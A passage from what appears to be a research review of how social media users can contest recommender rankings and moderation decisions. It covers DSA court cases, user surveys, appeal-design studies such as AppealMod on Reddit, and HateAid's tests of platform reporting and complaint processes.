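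A challenge to the ranking rule itself would cover everyone it affects, and organisations are better placed to bring one. In March 2026, a German court ordered TikTok to change parts of the recommender system and reporting mechanism on its website because they were not accessible and user-friendly enough under the DSA (Brandstätter, 2026, *TikTok must change web-based recommender and reporting tools, German court rules*). Bits of Freedom's case against Meta similarly changed how the company's apps work for all Dutch users.

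Both cases, however, concerned access to controls, not the fairness of a ranking formula. The DSA requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems but gives users no right to have one changed. Someone who objected to X's 0.75 multiplier would need another legal basis, such as discrimination law, and evidence from many accounts. Individuals can realistically contest the labels on their own accounts, but challenging ranking rules falls to regulators and well-funded groups.

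### What users say they want

*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports the largest survey on the subject. In October and November 2022, 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States chose the kind of feed they would prefer.

| Preferred feed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Based on what they had watched or read before | 37.8% |
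| Based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| Content in random order | 19.4% |
| Don't know | 24.7% |

The study counts people who chose random order as intending to contest personalised recommendations. They make up 25.7% of those who had a preference. The share choosing random order varied little between platforms, from 16.1% for the video app Kwai to 20.9% for Facebook. Germans were the most likely to choose it and Brazilians the least. People who knew more about how recommendations work or worried more about privacy were also more likely to choose it, while those who liked automatic recommendations were much less likely to. Thinking that social media is harmful made no significant difference after controlling for these other factors.

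"Contest" has an unusual meaning here, because choosing another feed is an immediate action rather than an appeal. The survey also measured intentions rather than behaviour, and the alternative it offered, a randomly ordered feed, is unattractive and available on few platforms. More people might have chosen the newest posts from accounts they follow, as about a quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' X users did. The survey therefore shows that a sizeable minority said they would give up personalisation, but not how many people want a way to challenge a ranking.

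Rezk and colleagues' very small study comes closer to that question. In three workshops in late 2025, 21 people tried out a Wikipedia search engine with two different ranking models. They asked for ways to report irrelevant or harmful results, adjust the ranking criteria, and see where the articles came from. Seeing how the system worked did not satisfy them if they couldn't act on what they saw. The participants had volunteered out of interest in the topic and were searching an encyclopedia, so their wishes may not match those of people scrolling a social feed.

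The workshops also showed how hard it is to object to a bad ranking without a notice. When the manipulated biography appeared among the results for Tylenol, participants accepted the list as genuine and questioned it only after the organisers prompted them several times. They were more critical of the filters in an earlier task, which one participant compared to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

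## Which appeal designs help users, and who is left out?

An appeal can be a single button, a text box, a questionnaire or a conversation with a moderator. Little evidence shows which design works best, partly because researchers have mostly measured how appeals feel to users and not whether they correct mistakes. Researchers know even less about people who never appeal.

### Appeals that didn't make decisions feel fairer

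Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), tested several appeal designs in a large online experiment. Participants considered a hypothetical case in which an automated system had made a moderation decision against the user. Some had no way to appeal, while others used one of the designs. The decision stood whatever they wrote. Participants who could appeal did not find the system fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than those who could not, and did not feel more in control, whichever design they used.

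In Vaccaro's earlier work on feed controls, by contrast, even a slider that did nothing useful raised satisfaction. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) reports both findings and notes that appeals did not improve perceptions, even though users called for human review of automated decisions. One possible reason is that moving the slider put new posts on the screen, while the appeals changed nothing that participants could see.

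People's appeals suggest another reason. They defended their behaviour, added context and often asked for human review. But many also objected to moderation itself, to automation, or to the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only uphold or reverse one decision cannot resolve a complaint that the platform leaves worse posts up every day.

People also care a lot about whether they win. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), American Facebook users each judged four moderation decisions, made by paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. How legitimate they found a decision depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* surveyed 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan and found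 that getting the outcome they preferred was what most consistently raised perceived legitimacy. Participants in both studies were answering surveys and had not lost posts of their own, but the results fit the 2020 experiment, where every appeal failed.

### Why feelings don't settle whether appeals work

The 2020 experiment included only people who lost their appeals, so it could not show whether an appeal design leads reviewers to correct more mistakes. In an invented example, a platform wrongly removes 200 posts, and the people who posted them all appeal. Half of them get only a button, and reviewers correct 40 of those 100 mistakes. The other half get a text box, and reviewers correct 70. A researcher who surveyed only the people who lost might find them equally angry in both groups, although the text box had saved 30 more posts.

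Conversely, a form that thanks people for their views could make them feel heard even if nobody reads what they write. To find out which design corrects more errors, a platform would have to randomly assign real appeals to different forms and have independent reviewers judge whether the final decisions were right.

Individual appeals cannot solve some problems. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recall that Facebook's software repeatedly suspended Native Americans because it classified their surnames as fake. One of them, Lance Brown Eyes, got his name back, but the software kept suspending others, and Facebook changed the process only in response to press coverage.

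The same researchers held nine design workshops with about 33 racial-minority users, LGBTQ+ users and artists in the United States. Participants wanted representation in the system for groups like theirs, better communication from platforms, and more compassion. Nobody has tested whether systems built that way make fewer mistakes. But representation would address objections to the rules themselves, which a better appeal form can't.

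### A longer form for banned Reddit users

The strongest evidence from real appeals comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers moderate each community. A banned user can appeal by replying to the ban message. That takes seconds, but the volunteers may then have to read through the user's history, ask questions and put up with abuse. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shifts some of this work to the user.

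With AppealMod, a bot replies to the appeal and sends the user a form. The user must copy out the reason for the ban, explain the rule in their own words, describe what led to their behaviour, and say what they would do differently. They must also pick out which of five sample comments the community would allow. Moderators see nothing until the user completes the form. They then read the answers, talk to the user if they wish, and make the decision themselves.

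The researchers tested AppealMod for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a community of more than 29 million members. When a user appealed, the researchers randomly assigned that user to AppealMod or to Reddit's usual process.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
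| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |

With the form, volunteer moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read but granted almost as many. They were also more likely to answer the appeals they saw (80% versus 60%), and they said the form gave them context they could not get elsewhere.

Only 24% of all users who appealed through AppealMod got an answer from a moderator, compared with 60% under the usual process. The success rate among appeals that moderators read rose from 11% to 32%, but mainly because fewer users got that far, so the increase doesn't mean that the community became three times as willing to forgive.

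### Did the form put off the wrong people?

Atreja and colleagues expected the form to discourage insincere and abusive users, and it did discourage abusive ones. Of the 57 people in the AppealMod group whose first message was toxic, according to automated scoring, 52 gave up. But 311 people in the group gave up, and about 259 of them had sent a first message that was not rated toxic.

It is much harder to tell whether those 259 were insincere. The researchers trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. People with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form, which is good evidence that users didn't drop out at random. But the model measures how closely a message resembles appeals that moderators granted in the past, so a sincere person who writes badly could score low.

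The study's regression suggests that even among people with a 50% predicted chance of winning their appeal, about 34% would not finish the form.

The similar number of granted appeals, 48 versus 42, is reassuring but not conclusive. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, a real loss could easily go undetected. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 24 fewer successful appeals to 11 more in a group of 442. The form may also have changed who succeeded, by helping some people make their case while driving away others who would have won under the old process.

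The r/pics moderators said they were more likely to lift bans for people who apologised and showed they knew the rules, so a granted appeal doesn't necessarily mean the ban was a mistake. Most of the questions suit people who broke a rule and want a second chance much better than people who were wrongly banned. Someone whose joke a moderator misunderstood, for example, has no misconduct to reflect on and may not want to admit to something they didn't do.

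In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, which is why the researchers added the instruction to copy out the reason. In four of the 88 pilot cases, the ban message gave no reason, so those users could not have answered properly.

The same form may not suit Facebook or TikTok, because Reddit's volunteer moderators have little time and no legal duty to provide an easy appeal, whereas the DSA requires large platforms to offer one. A company can get much of the benefit by making the questions optional, so that people can explain their case if they want to and nobody loses their appeal over an unfinished form.

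### What makes reporting feel fair

Forms for reporting posts also vary in design. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 Americans to report inappropriate posts in a simulation, each using one of 54 versions of the reporting process. The versions differed in how finely people could classify the violation, whether they saw the platform's guidelines, whether they had a text box, and whether they learned that a human or a bot would review the report.

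Showing the guidelines made the process seem more transparent, and the text box made people feel they had more of a voice. Participants also wanted to highlight the offending part of a post, track their report and hear the result promptly. Some worried that people would use false reports to get legitimate posts taken down.

The study deliberately measured how people reacted to submitting a report, whatever the platform later decided. It therefore supports adding guidelines and a text box, but it doesn't show that either leads to better decisions, or that people would still feel heard if the platform rejected their report. Shim and Jhaver point out that people who report posts have few or no ways to appeal.

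### When lawyers report abuse

HateAid, a German organisation that counsels people targeted by online abuse, tested the reporting and appeals process on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported 301 pieces of content, filed 134 complaints when platforms refused to act, and took 50 cases to outside dispute bodies. Its lawyers included only content they thought very likely to be illegal.

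This test is more informative than an ordinary reversal rate because someone had judged each case before the platform did. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) reports that platforms removed 44% of the content after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. After every available step, 57% of the content had been removed.

| Platform | Removed after a report, 2024 | Removed after a report, 2025 | Complaints upheld, 2024 | Complaints upheld, 2025 |
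|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 41% | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 29% | 40% | 33% | none |
| TikTok | 26% | 46% | 19% | none |
| X | about 67% | about 67% | 18% | 21% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% | none | none |

HateAid acknowledges that its results are not representative. The 134 complaints were spread over five platforms and two years, so a few cases can change a percentage considerably. HateAid also states elsewhere that all its 2025 complaints to Facebook failed. The platforms might dispute some of its legal judgements too, particularly on insults, where courts often disagree. Still, Facebook's own figure for early 2025 was similarly low, so legal expertise apparently didn't help HateAid much. About one in ten complaints to Facebook from people who had reported a post led to a removal.

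Meta's complaint system became faster, but this mainly meant that complaints were refused sooner. In 2024, Facebook took more than a week to answer half of HateAid's complaints. In 2025, it answered 94% within three days, but rejected nearly all of them.

Some people who report abuse can't complain about how the platform handled their report. HateAid found no complaint route on YouTube for reported comments, and none on X for reports that a post broke X's own rules. YouTube sent no decision on 48% of HateAid's reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025. TikTok acknowledged reports only inside the app and without a reference number, so a person who had reported several abusive comments could not tell which one an acknowledgement referred to.

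The forms can also discourage people. YouTube's form required people to swear to their statements "under penalty of perjury", and TikTok's form limited the explanation to 400 characters. Facebook's process for reporting illegal content was far longer than its ordinary reporting process, though Meta has since promised to shorten it. HateAid cites a user test by das NETTZ, another German organisation, in which people abandoned 27% of the reports they started on the platforms' illegal-content forms. Many felt overwhelmed by the choices or didn't know how to continue.

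Of the 50 disputes taken to outside bodies, 17 ended with the content removed, including four in which the platform removed it while the case was under way. The result depended heavily on the body. User Rights in Berlin agreed with HateAid in every case it closed, and 73% of the content in its cases was removed. ADROIT, in Malta, had decided none of its 11 cases, and the Austrian body RTR had decided one of 14. A person facing a wave of threats would have no obvious way to know which body to choose.

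### Is software deciding the appeals?

HateAid also looked for signs that platforms were automating their answers. In 2024, TikTok decided 76% of its complaints after exactly 30 minutes. Many slower decisions on reports also arrived at exact half-hour intervals. X decided 88% of complaints within an hour, although it says people oversee all of them.

These times are suspicious, but they are circumstantial evidence. A system that sends decisions in half-hourly batches would produce TikTok's pattern even if people had made every decision. X's speed is compatible with a brief human check, a person approving the result without reviewing it, or no human involvement. No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare the accuracy of appeals decided by software with those decided by people, so claims that automated appeals are worse, or just as good, are still mostly guesses.

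Automation may also fail on reports of "algospeak", which uses emojis or unusual characters to get abuse past filters. TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of the 2024 algospeak cases that HateAid describes as clearly illegal. People could read these comments easily, but if software can't, the person they target may never get a decision to appeal.

### Locked out, or never told

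Unlike someone whose post was removed, a suspended user may be locked out of the account that contains the notice, the appeal form and the evidence. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok content moderation* draws on interviews with people who had lost accounts. Transgender users and sex workers in particular described serious obstacles to getting their accounts back, and the study found loopholes that left room for discrimination, fraud and scams.

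This evidence is testimony, like the stories journalists and campaign groups have collected from suspended users, so it can't show whether transgender users lose more appeals than others with similar cases. Settling that would require platforms to release data on appeal outcomes or let researchers test matched accounts.

The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* recommends that Meta permanently ban established accounts run by real people only after a human review, with a clear and time-limited appeal. This proposal is expert opinion and is untested. But human review before the ban would protect people who can't log in, don't see the notice or don't know how to appeal, because it doesn't require them to act.

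Evidence about language is also indirect. AppealMod's form was only in English, and Atreja and colleagues suspect that this may have discouraged people with another first language, but they collected no data on it. Appeals Centre Europe offers its dispute form in seven languages, while the EU has 24 official ones. The monitoring group that won most of its disputes there over Slovak posts knew how to file them, but it is unknown how many ordinary Slovak speakers give up.

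Some users may think they have appealed when they haven't. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in moderation, describes "disagreement reports", which let users mark a decision as wrong without promising that the platform will review it. The company can use these reports to find faulty rules or software. Unless the screen makes clear that a report is not an appeal, a user could easily wait for an answer that will never come.

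People drop out at every stage of an appeal, and the losses compound. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts. Of the people who posted them, 80% see the notice, 60% of those realise they can appeal, 70% of those finish the form, and reviewers correct 75% of the mistakes that reach them. The platform then restores 252 posts (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75). If reviewers corrected 90% of the mistakes, it would restore 302. If instead clearer notices meant that 90% of those who saw them realised they could appeal, it would restore 378.

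These numbers are invented, and no platform publishes enough data to replace them with real ones. But the example shows why improving the appeal form may be the wrong first step. The text box Meta has promised could help reviewers correct more mistakes, but only for people who have found the appeal option.
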